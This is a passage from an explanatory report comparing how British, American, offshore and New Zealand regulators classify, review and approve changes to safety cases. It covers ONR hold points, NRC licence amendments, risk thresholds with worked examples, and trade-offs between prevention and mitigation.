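| 1 or A | A substantial increase in radiological risk, with a significant hazard off the site | Approves the change beforehand |
| 2 or B | A significant hazard on the site, but a low one off it | Receives information about the change |
| 3 or C | A minor hazard inside a building, and a very low one off the site | None |
| 4 or D | At most, a hazard in the immediate work area | None |

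The guide gives a dose of more than 5 millisieverts (0.5 rem) as an example of a significant hazard off the site. This isn't a legal threshold, and sites with lower hazards may use different criteria. A change also belongs in the highest class if it would significantly alter the principles and arguments of the safety case, even if the dose is hard to estimate.

The engineers classify a change by what the consequences would be if it were badly designed or carried out and no safety system intervened. ONR tells inspectors to check that operators use these "unmitigated" consequences. Some operators' procedures allow limited credit for an existing safety system, but only if the system is proven, the change clearly does not affect it, and it would work without anyone having to do anything extra.

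British engineers classify a change by how much harm it could do if it were done badly, whereas American screening looks for adverse effects. A better brake for a crane that carries spent fuel might pass the American screening and still fall into the highest British class. The British method seems better at catching mistakes that the designers haven't noticed, because engineers who misunderstand a change are likely to misjudge its benefits too. ONR's *LC20*, a companion guide on plants under construction, gives a related reason, warning that operators can put a change in too low a class if they are allowed to argue that a bad outcome is improbable.

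The method's disadvantage is that it puts many sensible improvements through a demanding process. ONR recognises this and asks operators to look for changes classed too high as well as too low, because needless reviews take engineers away from the changes that matter.

### The same job in two classes

Suppose a site's engineers want to fit new motors and brakes to two cranes of the same model. One crane lifts flasks of spent nuclear fuel, and the other lifts clean, empty drums in a warehouse. For the first crane, the engineers assume that the new brake fails, the flask falls and breaks open, and nothing stops the radioactive material from escaping. They calculate that somebody living nearby would receive 20 millisieverts, so the job goes into class 1. The second crane could drop a drum on a worker but could not release radioactivity. Its job goes into class 4 because the classes are based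 on nuclear safety.

For the warehouse crane, an engineer might write a page of justification, which a colleague checks before the fitters start work. The operator then records the job in its register of modifications and updates the drawings and maintenance instructions. ONR would not normally learn of the change unless an inspector happened to select that job for review.

Minor jobs like this can still go wrong, usually in the paperwork. In February 2025, inspectors at the Dungeness B power station found that staff had altered a waste-sorting cabinet properly but had not effectively updated its operating and maintenance documents. ONR's *Dungeness B* (2025) describes this as an isolated example of lower significance. The inspectors also found that several modifications had not fully moved to their next stage, with little apparent effect on safety. They judged that the station was classifying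 its modifications appropriately and rated it green.

For the fuel crane, the engineers must write a full justification. They consider what else a falling flask could hit, whether the heavier motor overloads the crane's supports, and whether the driver can still do everything the safety case expects. They must also check every other safety case that relies on the crane. Someone independent of the design then reviews both the justification and the class.

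After that, the proposal goes to the site's nuclear safety committee, which every licensee must have under condition 13. The committee needs at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. Five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can object to a member, and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee only gives advice, but if the licensee intends to reject any of that advice, it must tell ONR why as soon as practicable.

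The condition also allows for proposals too urgent to wait for a meeting, but the operator must follow a procedure that the committee has considered and ONR has approved, and can't relax that procedure on its own. A 2026 ONR report describes a request by the company building Hinkley Point C for approval to amend both its committee's terms of reference and its arrangements for urgent proposals.

Once the committee has finished, the operator sends the justification for the fuel crane to ONR. The work may have several hold points, which are stages that nobody may pass without a release. There might be one before the new brake first holds a test weight and another before the crane lifts a flask. The operator's managers can release some hold points, but only ONR can release others.

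### How ONR holds or releases a change

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) separates two kinds of power. "Primary" powers come from the licence conditions and are legally binding, and failing to comply with one is a criminal offence. Under condition 22, ONR can specify that the operator needs its consent to start a modification or move to the next stage. It can also direct the operator to halt work already under way, which then needs consent to restart.

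ONR finds its primary powers inflexible and often unnecessary, so it also uses "derived" powers, which an operator gives it through the operator's own procedure. For example, the procedure may require ONR's agreement before any class 1 modification begins. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but an operator may prefer them because it can update the arrangements as circumstances change, after consulting ONR. If an operator ignored a decision made under derived powers, ONR would consider using its primary powers or taking other enforcement action.

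A "consent" under condition 22 uses a primary power, but an "agreement" to a modification normally uses a derived one. ONR can issue either as a formal document called a licence instrument, and the operator waits for it. For less significant work, ONR may release a hold point by email or in meeting minutes. It may also accept a safety case "for information only", meaning it will take no formal action and the operator may proceed.

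A recent change at Devonport Royal Dockyard went through most of these steps. The dockyard had used a dry dock, 15 Dock, to maintain Trafalgar-class nuclear submarines and wanted to use it for the newer Astute class. It refurbished the dock, wrote a new safety case and revised some of the actions it expected from staff. Its nuclear safety committee met in March 2024 and advised the company to endorse the case. ONR took advice from five kinds of specialist and consulted the environmental and defence nuclear regulators, neither of which objected. ONR's *Commencement of Astute Class Submarine Base Maintenance Periods in 15 Dock* (2025) then recommended a licence instrument giving ONR's agreement. The report relied partly on an inspection record dated January 2025, ten months after the committee met. ONR usually tells operators to allow three months, but the time depends on the scope and quality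 of the submission.

The Devonport request came under the company's own arrangements, so the company's procedure also contained the duty to wait for ONR's agreement. The site licence did not require a fresh application, even though the dock was about to receive a different class of submarine.

EDF's graphite case took a lighter route. ONR had formally agreed to an earlier version in 2022 (*Agreement to NP/SC 7810*, 2022). EDF put the extension to 18 terawatt-days in category 2, where ONR's general guide expects the operator only to inform it. ONR nevertheless asked to review the case, and a project inspector prepared letters allowing the two stations to proceed. So a category 2 change can still have to wait for ONR if ONR decides it should.

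ONR gives three reasons for intervening in lower classes. The operator may have put an activity in too low a class. It may have split a large project into small proposals that would together belong in a higher class. Or early work that looks harmless may rule out a safer design later. For instance, when a company pours the foundations for a new waste store, no radioactive material is present, but the company may no longer be able to move the store further from its neighbours.

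ONR can also change how much needs its permission across a whole group of sites. ONR's *PR-01653 Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025) concerns emergency plans at former reactor sites and lower-level waste sites. The licence conditions let ONR choose which parts of an operator's arrangements to approve, and later withdraw that approval. ONR can therefore adapt more quickly than the NRC, which had to rewrite its rule in 1999, but outsiders must look beyond the licence text to find out what needs approval.

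### Plants under construction

Condition 20 covers changes to a plant's design before the plant is finished. It has the same basic parts as condition 22, namely classification, stages, documents that justify the change, and consent where ONR specifies it. It gives ONR no power to halt the design change, but condition 19 lets ONR halt construction. According to ONR, most permissions under condition 20 rely on derived powers.

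The main difference is how complete the justification has to be. A company that is still building a reactor may want to reroute a cooling pipe before it has chosen every valve and bracket. ONR generally accepts this because there is no nuclear risk until the company brings in radioactive material. The review is meant to establish that the new route is mature enough to go into the reference design. The company must record whatever it has yet to justify, and justify all of it before introducing any radiological hazard.

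Companies also have to distinguish design changes from ordinary design development. If the accepted drawings show a pipe without specifying its brackets, choosing the brackets is development. Moving the pipe into a room that contains a backup pump is a change, because one leak could then disable both the pipe and the pump. The boundary could be hard to draw in a project with thousands of unfinished details, and a company in a hurry has some reason to classify a change as development.

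ONR also distinguished between work with and without radioactive material when it regulated the equipment for emptying an old waste silo at Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site. *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities* (McFadden, 2020) explains that the company needed formal permission during installation, so that ONR could ensure the design was safe. It did not need formal permission for inactive commissioning, when staff test equipment without radioactive waste, but would need it again for active commissioning, when the waste arrives.

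### Offshore platforms and New Zealand railways

The offshore regulations of 2015 put more of the decision into law. If an operator's revision to its safety case makes a "material change", it has no effect until the regulator has accepted it. The operator must normally submit the proposed text, with the alterations clearly shown, at least three months in advance. For combined operations, in which two or more installations work together, the period is six weeks. The regulator can shorten either period.

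Under the regulations, moving a production platform to a new location or converting it for a non-production use is always a material change. Work on a well is never a material change, but it has its own notification rules. The operator must usually give the regulator 21 days' notice, or ten for some jobs that involve no drilling, and must not begin if the regulator objects.

Elsewhere the operator must decide what is material. *Material change to a safety case* (2011), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote under the previous regulations, defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. A change can be material even if no safeguard has to change. If a platform will store twice as much oil, the operator's engineers may conclude that the existing fire pumps are still powerful enough, but the regulator accepted those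 pumps for half the oil, so it needs to consider them again. HSE's examples also include a new owner, a major change of contractor and the use of equipment beyond its design life, none of which necessarily involves physical work.

HSE issued this sheet because some operators were still struggling to decide which changes were material. OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the offshore industry's trade association, says that the decision can still be challenging under the newer 2015 regulations. The guidance grades example changes as "yes", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" or "no", and lists factors that could move each one up or down the scale. Operators can ask the regulator when they are in doubt. The regulator can also challenge a decision that a change is not material, call in the whole safety case or order a revision.

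Offshore operators also have a legal duty to follow the procedures in their safety case that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. An operator accused of departing from them can defend itself by proving that following them was not in the best interests of people's safety and that there was not enough time to revise the case. Outside such emergencies, an operator must revise the case before departing from these procedures.

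New Zealand's rail rules have three levels, including the "change notification" and the "variation". A change notification is for a planned change whose safety risk is already covered by the approved safety case. The railway must notify NZTA, the country's transport agency, before making the change and point to the relevant parts of the case, but it does not need a new approval. A variation is for a change that affects safety and that the case does not cover. The railway must apply and wait for approval, which may take up to 40 working days.

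For example, a freight company whose safety case explains how it tests and introduces new wagons could probably add another wagon of a familiar type just by notifying the agency. It would need a variation to start carrying passengers, because its case would contain nothing about evacuating a crowded train. A small change may also need a variation if it affects several sections of the case. The agency presumably wants to see the combined effect, which would be hard to judge from separate notifications.

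The third level is a complete replacement of the safety case, which suits a company that has adopted a new approach or has many changes to make. It can also be appropriate when the railway's activities stay the same, for instance after an assessment has found problems. The company keeps its licence, but the agency reviews the whole safety case again. It uses the same approval process as for the safety case in a licence application, and again may take up to 40 working days.

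The New Zealand test depends heavily on how much the original case covers. A railway with a broad and detailed case can make more changes by notification, which encourages it to plan ahead but also to write vaguely, so that almost anything seems to fall within the case. The agency can prevent this only by rejecting vague wording when it first approves the case.

### How do regulators stop small changes from adding up?

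Classifying each change by its worst outcome may not reveal a gradual loss of margin. Suppose a plant's emergency generator can supply 1,000 kilowatts and has to supply 900 in an accident. Over several years, engineers connect a heater, a set of lights and a small pump, each using 40 kilowatts. None of these could cause a serious release on its own, so each might go into a low class. Together they raise the load to 1,020 kilowatts, and the generator may fail when the plant needs it.

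If each engineer starts from the original 900 kilowatts, each calculates a new load of 940 and nobody sees a problem. If the plant updates its safety case after each job, the engineer who wants to add the pump starts from 980 and sees that there is not enough capacity. ONR therefore expects operators to add modifications to the affected safety cases promptly and to keep an accurate register of those planned and completed. A key indicator for ONR is the number of jobs with the physical work complete but the file still open, since a large backlog may mean that staff are working from outdated documents.

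Inspectors also check whether an operator has divided one significant change into smaller ones. When a project needs several stages, ONR may expect a "master" proposal that assesses their overall effect. If the heater, lights and pump in the example were all part of one project to refurbish a control building, a master proposal would show the full 120 kilowatts at the start. A master proposal would not help if three departments requested them in different years for unrelated reasons.

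A plant can keep accurate records and still use up most of its margin in permitted steps, as with the American dose allowance. The generator could go from 900 to 980 kilowatts without breaking any limit. Condition 15 therefore requires operators to review and reassess their safety cases periodically, and ONR can direct an operator to review its safety case and report the results.

ONR's *Assessment of the Heysham 2 and Torness third periodic safety review (PSR3)* supported a decision letter confirming that EDF's ten-yearly review was adequate to justify operation from 2020 to 2030. Within that decade, EDF has already obtained the 2022 agreement and the 2024 extension for its graphite cores. A ten-yearly review would be far too slow to control graphite ageing by itself, so EDF also inspects the cores regularly. After each inspection, it sets a period for which it can justify running the reactor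 within the limits of its safety cases.

Offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years and send the regulator a summary, usually within 28 days of finishing. They do not have to resubmit the whole case for acceptance at each review. If the summary causes concern, the regulator can direct the operator to revise the case. If the regulator rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the operator must then stop operating the installation until the suspension is lifted. The regulator's decision to use this sanction may depend on the operator's own summary.

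### Should operators classify their own changes?

The main argument for operator-run procedures is that operators know their plants best. McFadden describes British nuclear regulation as "goal-setting", meaning that the law sets what an operator must achieve and the operator uses its expertise to decide how. A fixed list of criteria that suited a power reactor might make little sense for a submarine dock or a silo of mixed waste from the 1950s.

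Operator-run procedures can also avoid delay, which is dangerous at the Sellafield silo because the building is deteriorating and the waste inside could catch fire if air gets in. According to McFadden, writing from within ONR, the regulator concluded that its earlier regulation of such facilities had relied too much on procedure and had prevented progress in reducing the hazard. McFadden called the later progress an early indication that the new approach was effective. But the company had paused the work in 2013 for several reasons, including rapidly rising costs, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from lighter regulation.

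However, operators have a reason to choose a low class. A class 1 change can involve a committee meeting, months of waiting and questions from several specialists, while a class 3 change normally doesn't involve the regulator at all. Even an honest manager may find the argument for class 3 more persuasive when a reactor is out of service.

Independent review inside the company reduces this risk, but the reviewers may share their colleagues' assumptions. Condition 13 requires only one member of the safety committee to come from outside the operation. ONR warns that inadequate internal challenge has contributed to major accidents. Outsiders would also find a British decision harder to check than an American one, because they would need the operator's own procedure as well as the published rule.

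ONR's published inspections are fairly reassuring. Besides the green rating at Dungeness B, inspectors gave Sellafield green ratings for its control of modifications in ONR (2023) and ONR's *Sellafield* (2024). The 2023 inspection also examined whether the site classified changes consistently under its different licence conditions. But inspectors look at a sample of files, and the ratings do not show what proportion of low-class changes should have been classed higher. To estimate that, ONR would have to reclassify a random selection of class 3 and class 4 files without seeing the operator's classification, then compare the results.

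The case for letting operators classify their own changes therefore depends on how often somebody outside the company checks changes in the lower classes. ONR will look at the highest class anyway. For the lower ones, ONR says only that on large or multi-stage projects it "can be useful to occasionally sample" how operators apply their classification arrangements. More frequent sampling would take much less work than approving every change, and it would give operators a stronger reason to classify changes correctly.

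## What does the regulator examine when approval is needed?

Before an operator applies for an amendment, its engineers should have concluded that the change is safe. The regulator's staff then decide whether they agree, concentrating on the change and the parts of the safety analysis it affects. In the United States, the public can also comment and ask for a hearing, but the amendment may take effect before the hearing.

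### From application to safety evaluation

US operators must fully describe the change they want. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, adds that they should identify every part of the licensing basis that the change may affect and consider the original reason for each requirement. For example, an operator that wants to test a valve once a year instead of every three months would need to list the technical specification that sets the interval, the accidents in which the valve has to close, and the valve's test history. If the quarterly tests began because valves of that model used to stick, the operator should explain why they no longer stick.

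The staff judge an amendment by the same considerations as an original licence, as far as these apply, and explain their reasoning in a safety evaluation. The operator has to justify its methods and data. If the staff find a gap, they send a request for additional information. For the valve, they might ask how often the same model has failed at other plants, or whether a valve that sits still for a year is more likely to stick than one that moves every three months.

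The NRC publishes target times for these reviews, measured from when the staff accept the application for review to when they issue the final safety evaluation.

| Amendment to an operating reactor's licence | Target |
|---|---|
| Emergency or other urgent change | 1 month |
| Small power increase justified by more accurate measurement | 6 months |
| Standard change to technical specifications, by a streamlined process | 7 months |
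| Most others, including large power increases | 12 months |

In May 2025, the NRC aligned its milestones, including an 18-month target for a new reactor licence, with President Trump's executive order. The order calls for binding deadlines, which the agency plans to set in a later rule.

Refusals seem to be rare, at least for one common type of application. Under 10 CFR 50.69, operators can apply to relax special requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. Between 2014 and about the end of 2024, the NRC received 70 such applications, counted by reactor. It had approved 63 by the end of that period and was still reviewing the other seven. The reviews may still have been strict, because operators might apply only when they expect to succeed, and they can correct weak points in response to the staff's questions. Judging how strict they were would require comparing the original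 applications with what the NRC finally approved.

### Why can an amendment take effect before a hearing?

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC amended the damaged reactor's licence to let the operator vent gas from the containment building. Opponents sued for a prior hearing (*Sholly v. NRC*), and a federal appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Act required one. According to the NRC, Congress responded by directing it to limit the right to a prior hearing to amendments that involve "significant hazards considerations". NRC's *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983) then informed operators of the first rules for judging whether an amendment involves them.

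Under 10 CFR 50.92, an amendment involves no significant hazards consideration if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analysed, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. These criteria resemble those that decide whether an operator needs approval at all, but they set a higher threshold. In the earlier example, the rise in a calculated dose from 10 to 12 rem needed approval, but the operator could still argue that it was not significant.

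Under 10 CFR 50.91, as reproduced by FindLaw, the operator must send its own analysis of this question with the application. The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and invites comments and requests for a hearing. PolicyRisk's *NRC Shares Safe Nuclear License Updates from Late 2025* lists the deadlines for one batch of amendments from December 2025 as 19 February 2026 for comments and 23 March for hearing requests. The NRC normally waits 60 days after the notice before it issues an amendment, but it can act sooner if it finds no significant hazards consideration or if a delay would force the plant to reduce power or shut down.

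With that finding, the agency can also make the amendment effective immediately while a request for a hearing is pending, as NRC's *Biweekly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* explains. Any hearing the law requires takes place afterwards, so opponents can still win, but the plant may have been running with the change for months by then.

The finding is separate from a judgement that the amendment is safe, though the two are easily confused. When the NRC was writing the rules, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the criteria were meaningless and would lead reviewers to reason that any safe amendment posed no significant hazard. Comments within the NRC on the draft final rule noted that Congress had agreed the two questions should be kept apart, and that the agency still needed to reply to the group.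 Suppose an operator wants to store twice as much spent fuel in a pool and add a new cooling system. The staff might conclude that this is safe, yet the change could raise serious enough questions to require a hearing first. If reviewers merged the two questions, nobody would get a prior hearing on an amendment that the staff were ready to approve.

### How much extra risk is acceptable?

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes one way to use risk estimates to justify an amendment. It is written for water-cooled reactors, and operators may use other methods. The NRC expects a change to comply with the regulations, unless the operator is also seeking an exemption. The change should also be consistent with defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, and any increase in risk should be small. The operator should then monitor the effects.

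The guide measures the increase in risk by core damage frequency and large early release frequency. These stand in for the public's risk of dying from cancer and of dying soon after an accident, respectively. The NRC's safety goals are to keep such risks to about 0.1 per cent of the other risks people face. The guide sorts changes into three regions, and a change has to be acceptable on both measures.

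| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change only if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ respectively |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider the change |

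An invented example shows how an operator would use the table. A reactor has two emergency generators for when the electricity grid fails. The operator wants permission to repair them for longer while the reactor is running, which would mean 14 more days a year with only one generator available. (A companion guide deals with time limits of this kind, but the general regions are enough for the example.)

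Suppose that the grid fails once in 50 years, and that one failure in ten leads to core damage if the plant has no emergency power. Two available generators both fail one time in 200, whereas a single generator fails one time in 20. The core damage frequency from loss of power is then

0.02 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year with both generators available, and

0.02 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year with only one.

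The difference is 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but it applies for only 14 extra days. The increase is therefore

9 × 10⁻⁵ × 14/365 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This falls in the middle region. If one core-damage accident in 20 causes a large early release, the large early release frequency rises by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, also in the middle region. The NRC would consider the application if the plant's total core damage frequency were, say, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and its large early release frequency were also below its limit.

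The operator might improve its case by bringing in a portable generator during repairs. If the portable generator fails one time in four, the core damage frequency with one main generator out of service falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The increase over the extra 14 days is then only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is in the lowest region. The increase in large early releases would also be in the lowest region.

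The NRC treats the boundaries between regions as approximate because the models are approximate, and it reviews a change more intensively as the result approaches a boundary. But operators must treat the limits as fixed when they approve changes themselves. The limits in the proposed 50.59(e) are also half those for the lowest region.

Operators can combine several changes in one application so that a reduction in risk from one helps offset an increase from another, which the eight criteria in 50.59 do not allow. The NRC limits these combinations. For example, an operator should not make a fairly likely accident more frequent and offset it by improving the plant's response to a rare earthquake. The combination also should not create a significant new way for an accident to develop. These limits seem sensible, because the estimated benefit in a rare earthquake is likely to be much less certain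 than the added risk from an accident that engineers have seen before.

### Why isn't the risk figure enough?

The portable generator would solve the problem only if staff could move it into place, connect it and start it, perhaps during the storm that brought down the grid. The NRC prefers engineered systems for safety functions, so the operator would have to show that it was not relying too heavily on staff and procedures to make up for missing equipment.

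The calculation also assumed that the portable generator and the remaining main generator would fail independently. If both used fuel from the same contaminated tank, they could fail together. In the extreme case where the portable generator always failed when the main one did, the increase would return to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Engineers can add the shared tank to the model once they think of it, but the NRC judges defence in depth separately mainly because the model may omit causes that no one has thought of.

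The guide divides a plant's defences into four layers: a robust design that makes accidents less likely to start, systems that stop an event from damaging the core, containment of radioactive material, and measures such as evacuation that protect the public. The NRC asks whether the change significantly weakens any layer and whether a reasonable balance remains among them. It also asks about backup equipment, causes that could disable several systems at once, physical barriers, human error and the plant's original design criteria. Operators may support their answers with risk estimates, but they can't justify the balance among the layers with those estimates alone.

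Safety margins need separate attention partly because a risk model simplifies a continuous range of conditions into a limited number of cases. Suppose an accident requires 100 litres of cooling water a second. A pump that delivers 130 litres a second and one that delivers 101 both succeed, so the model may give the same core damage frequency for either. But the larger pump makes the plant safer if the engineers have underestimated the water needed. The NRC therefore expects the plant to keep meeting approved codes and the acceptance limits in its safety analysis, or to propose new limits that leave enough room for uncertainty.

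A critic could object that these extra requirements preserve costly equipment that barely affects risk. The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, be more generous and let operators remove any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure did little to reduce risk or its benefits did not justify its cost. The agency chose a stricter policy because its estimates are uncertain and new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry. Whether this policy is worth the cost depends mostly on how complete the risk models are. If they captured nearly every serious accident, many of the separate checks would be redundant. Decisions are also harder to predict because reviewers can disagree about what counts as a "significant" loss of defence in depth.

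### How does ONR sample a safety case?

Before agreeing to a modification, ONR's specialists normally check only part of the safety case. They choose the claims that matter most to safety and follow them through the argument to the evidence. They can also draw on ONR's inspections, as they did for the submarine dock at Devonport.

The choice of what to check strongly affects whether an inspector finds serious errors. If a safety case relied on 200 calculations and ten contained serious errors, an inspector who checked 20 at random would miss all ten about one time in three. An inspector who started with the calculations on which the most dangerous faults depend would probably do better, but might still miss a mistake in a part of the case that looked routine.

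For the fuel crane in the previous section, an inspector might choose to check the claim that the new brake can hold a loaded flask if the motor fails. If the operator's test certificate shows that the test used a weight lighter than a full flask, the inspector could ask for another test or for a calculation that justifies relying on the first one. ONR can withhold its consent or agreement in the meantime, and the crane cannot pass the hold point. In practice, ONR may refuse a modification this way without ever formally rejecting it, because the operator either supplies better evidence, changes the design or gives up the modification. The inspector should also ask how the operator's own reviewers missed the problem, because they may have missed similar ones in the parts that ONR did not sample.

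### Faster hearings and fewer environmental reviews

The NRC changed two parts of its amendment process in 2026, the first of which was hearings. According to the National Law Review, the final rule of 3 November applies to proceedings announced on or after 3 December 2026. The NRC expects hearings on most licence amendments to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months, and those on the expedited track to finish in less than six. This track covers small and moderate power increases, standard changes to technical specifications, and applications that both qualify for an environmental exclusion and rely on an earlier NRC approval that settles the relevant issues.

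Judges now have stricter deadlines for ruling on hearing requests, and can extend them only in extraordinary circumstances. Challengers must identify the legal requirement behind each objection and say whether the application omits something or deals with it inadequately. The NRC dropped a proposal that would have made challengers argue the merits of an objection before a judge had decided whether to admit it. It also dropped proposed limits on representation by non-lawyers, which could have made it harder for small local groups to take part.

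The second change concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. For a decision with potentially significant effects, the NRC writes an environmental impact statement. If the effects are uncertain or probably minor, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. It needs neither for a "categorical exclusion", a type of decision that it has already found to have no significant effect.

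NRC's *Categorical Exclusions From Environmental Review* (2026), a rule in force since 29 April, extends these exclusions to changes in requirements for fire protection, emergency planning, security and quality assurance, and to many changes to inspection and maintenance. To qualify, these changes must not disturb previously undisturbed ground, significantly increase radiation exposure, significantly change what the plant releases or increase the risk from accidents. The NRC can still require a fuller review in special circumstances.

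The NRC also stopped using "no significant hazards consideration" as a condition for an exclusion, because that test determines when a hearing must take place and has nothing to do with environmental law. The staff still evaluates safety when an exclusion applies. The NRC is already proposing to add more categories of exclusion.

The evidence for the environmental rule is fairly strong. Between 2010 and 2021, the NRC wrote about 250 environmental assessments for four of the types of decision that the rule newly excludes. About 125 concerned storage casks for spent fuel, and 51 concerned fire protection, emergency planning or security. The NRC found no significant impact in any of the 250 or so. Unless the assessments were poor, most of that work changed nothing, and the staff could have spent the time on safety reviews. However, outsiders will have fewer documents to read, because the NRC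 does not have to write a separate explanation when it finds no special circumstances.

Supporters of the hearing rule argue that the old process delayed decisions without making plants safer. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) contends that many of the old process's problems had little to do with material safety or environmental issues, and some disputes dragged on over matters of limited importance to the public. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports the NRC's estimate that the proposed version would save it and hearing participants $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030.

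The argument about delay is weaker for amendments than for new reactors. When the NRC finds no significant hazards consideration, the operator can use the amendment while the hearing continues, so a slow hearing costs money and creates uncertainty but doesn't necessarily delay the change. Faster hearings could even help opponents in these cases, because a successful challenge would come sooner, but shorter deadlines could leave them less time to find an expert and understand a technical application.

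A more serious concern is whether the NRC has enough experienced people to review applications properly. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) records that 357 people left the agency between October 2025 and June 2026, and it hired only 72. The gap narrowed in the last three months, when 68 left and 55 joined, but the NRC took on about 50 summer interns then, who may account for much of the hiring.

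FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". He expected interns and fellows to replace them. Senators at the same hearing asked whether the pressure for speed could lead to skipped steps. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. The NRC says it aims to "safely reach licensing decisions faster, using fewer resources".

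Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has also capped the fees it charges for these reviews. The caps make costs predictable for operators, but the agency presumably has to absorb the extra cost when a review is unexpectedly difficult. A reviewer with a deadline, a capped budget and fewer senior colleagues has more reason to accept a doubtful answer than to ask another question.

None of this proves that recent safety evaluations are worse. If reviews were becoming less thorough, an early sign might be fewer staff questions about similar applications. The NRC counts its requests for additional information, so outsiders could look for such a decline. They would also need to compare the quality of the evidence in the applications, because better evidence should lead to fewer questions.

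## What happens when a safety strategy moves from mitigation to prevention?

Some of the hardest changes to judge improve one part of a safety case and weaken another. For example, an operator may want to add a measure that makes an accident less likely and stop relying on another that limits the harm. The American rules for reactors and for fuel plants both allow this without a fresh licence, but the operator will often need approval first.

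A plant at Savannah River in South Carolina was meant to turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Its designers chose to rely on prevention for two serious hazards before the NRC authorised construction in 2005. The licensing record shows no hazard moving from mitigation to prevention afterwards, so the plant is not a good example of such a change.

### Why do engineers prefer prevention?

DOE-STD-3009, the US Energy Department's standard for analysing the safety of its nuclear facilities, recommends that designers favour equipment over procedures, passive equipment (which works without power or moving parts) over active equipment, and controls that prevent accidents over those that mitigate them.

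There are practical reasons to prefer prevention. Preventing an accident protects everyone, including the workers who would have been closest to it, whom a filter in the chimney would not protect. It also keeps the plant's other safety equipment from being damaged. Mitigation equipment may have to work in terrible conditions, such as a pump that must keep running in a burning building.

These preferences can conflict. At the petrol depot in the first section, the wall around the tank is passive but mitigative, while a second high-level switch is preventive but active. Engineers could reasonably disagree about which to buy first. A preference for prevention is a reason to add the switch, but it doesn't justify removing the wall.

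If the company demolished the wall, it would lose protection against leaks whose causes its engineers had not considered. The switches prevent only overfilling, whereas the wall holds the petrol however it escapes, including when the tank rusts through or a lorry hits it.

On the first section's figures, swapping the wall for a second switch leaves the average toll unchanged, because fires become ten times rarer but kill ten people instead of one. But suppose the engineers have overlooked other leaks, which cause a fire once in 20,000 years. The average toll is then

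(1 × 10⁻⁴ + 5 × 10⁻⁵) × 1 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year before the swap, and

(1 × 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁵) × 10 = 6 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year after it.

The swap has made the depot four times as dangerous, and the engineers' own calculation would show no change at all.

### Fewer accidents but a larger dose

The reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.59, makes it difficult to trade mitigation for prevention without approval. Suppose an accident is expected once in 10,000 years and would give someone at the site boundary a dose of 10 rem. The operator installs a preventive system that reduces the frequency to once in 100,000 years, and removes a filter, which raises the dose to 20 rem. Multiplying frequency by dose gives

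10⁻⁴ × 10 = 10⁻³ rem a year before the change, and

10⁻⁵ × 20 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ rem a year after it.

The expected dose has fallen fivefold. But if the regulatory limit is 25 rem, the operator may add only 1.5 rem to the accident dose without approval, and this change adds 10 rem. The change therefore needs a licence amendment, however much rarer the accident has become. The NRC's proposals of July 2026 would not alter this, because they would not change the dose criterion.

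This looks like a flaw, since the rule makes it harder to improve a plant's safety. The operator would also have to keep running the more dangerous version of the plant while the NRC considered the application, which could take a year.

However, the operator can usually avoid that delay by installing the preventive system first and keeping the filter. If the new system has no harmful side effects, this step probably needs no approval. The expected dose then falls to

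10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁴ rem a year,

which is lower than in either of the other cases. Removing the filter afterwards would double it. The fivefold improvement is therefore really a tenfold improvement from the new system, half of which the operator wants to give back to save the cost of the filter. That may be a sensible saving, but it is not urgent.

The argument about delay is stronger when the two measures can't coexist, perhaps because the new equipment has to go where the filter is now. Even then, a review seems worthwhile because the two halves of the calculation are not equally reliable. Engineers can test how much material a filter catches, but they can't run a plant for thousands of years to check that an accident has become ten times rarer. If the new system made no difference to the frequency, the change would double the expected dose.

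The criterion is better understood as a safeguard than as a flaw, because a larger dose leads only to an outside check of the operator's claim, rather than automatic refusal. The operator can present both effects together in its application, and the NRC can accept the larger dose if the evidence for the lower frequency is good.

### What do the fuel-facility rules require?

Plants that make nuclear fuel come under a different part of the regulations, 10 CFR Part 70. Their operators must write an integrated safety analysis, which lists the possible accidents and the controls against each one. Section 70.61 sets the standard that these controls must meet. The standard covers both chemical harm and radiation, and its main radiation thresholds are as follows.

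| | High-consequence accident | Intermediate-consequence accident |
|---|---|---|
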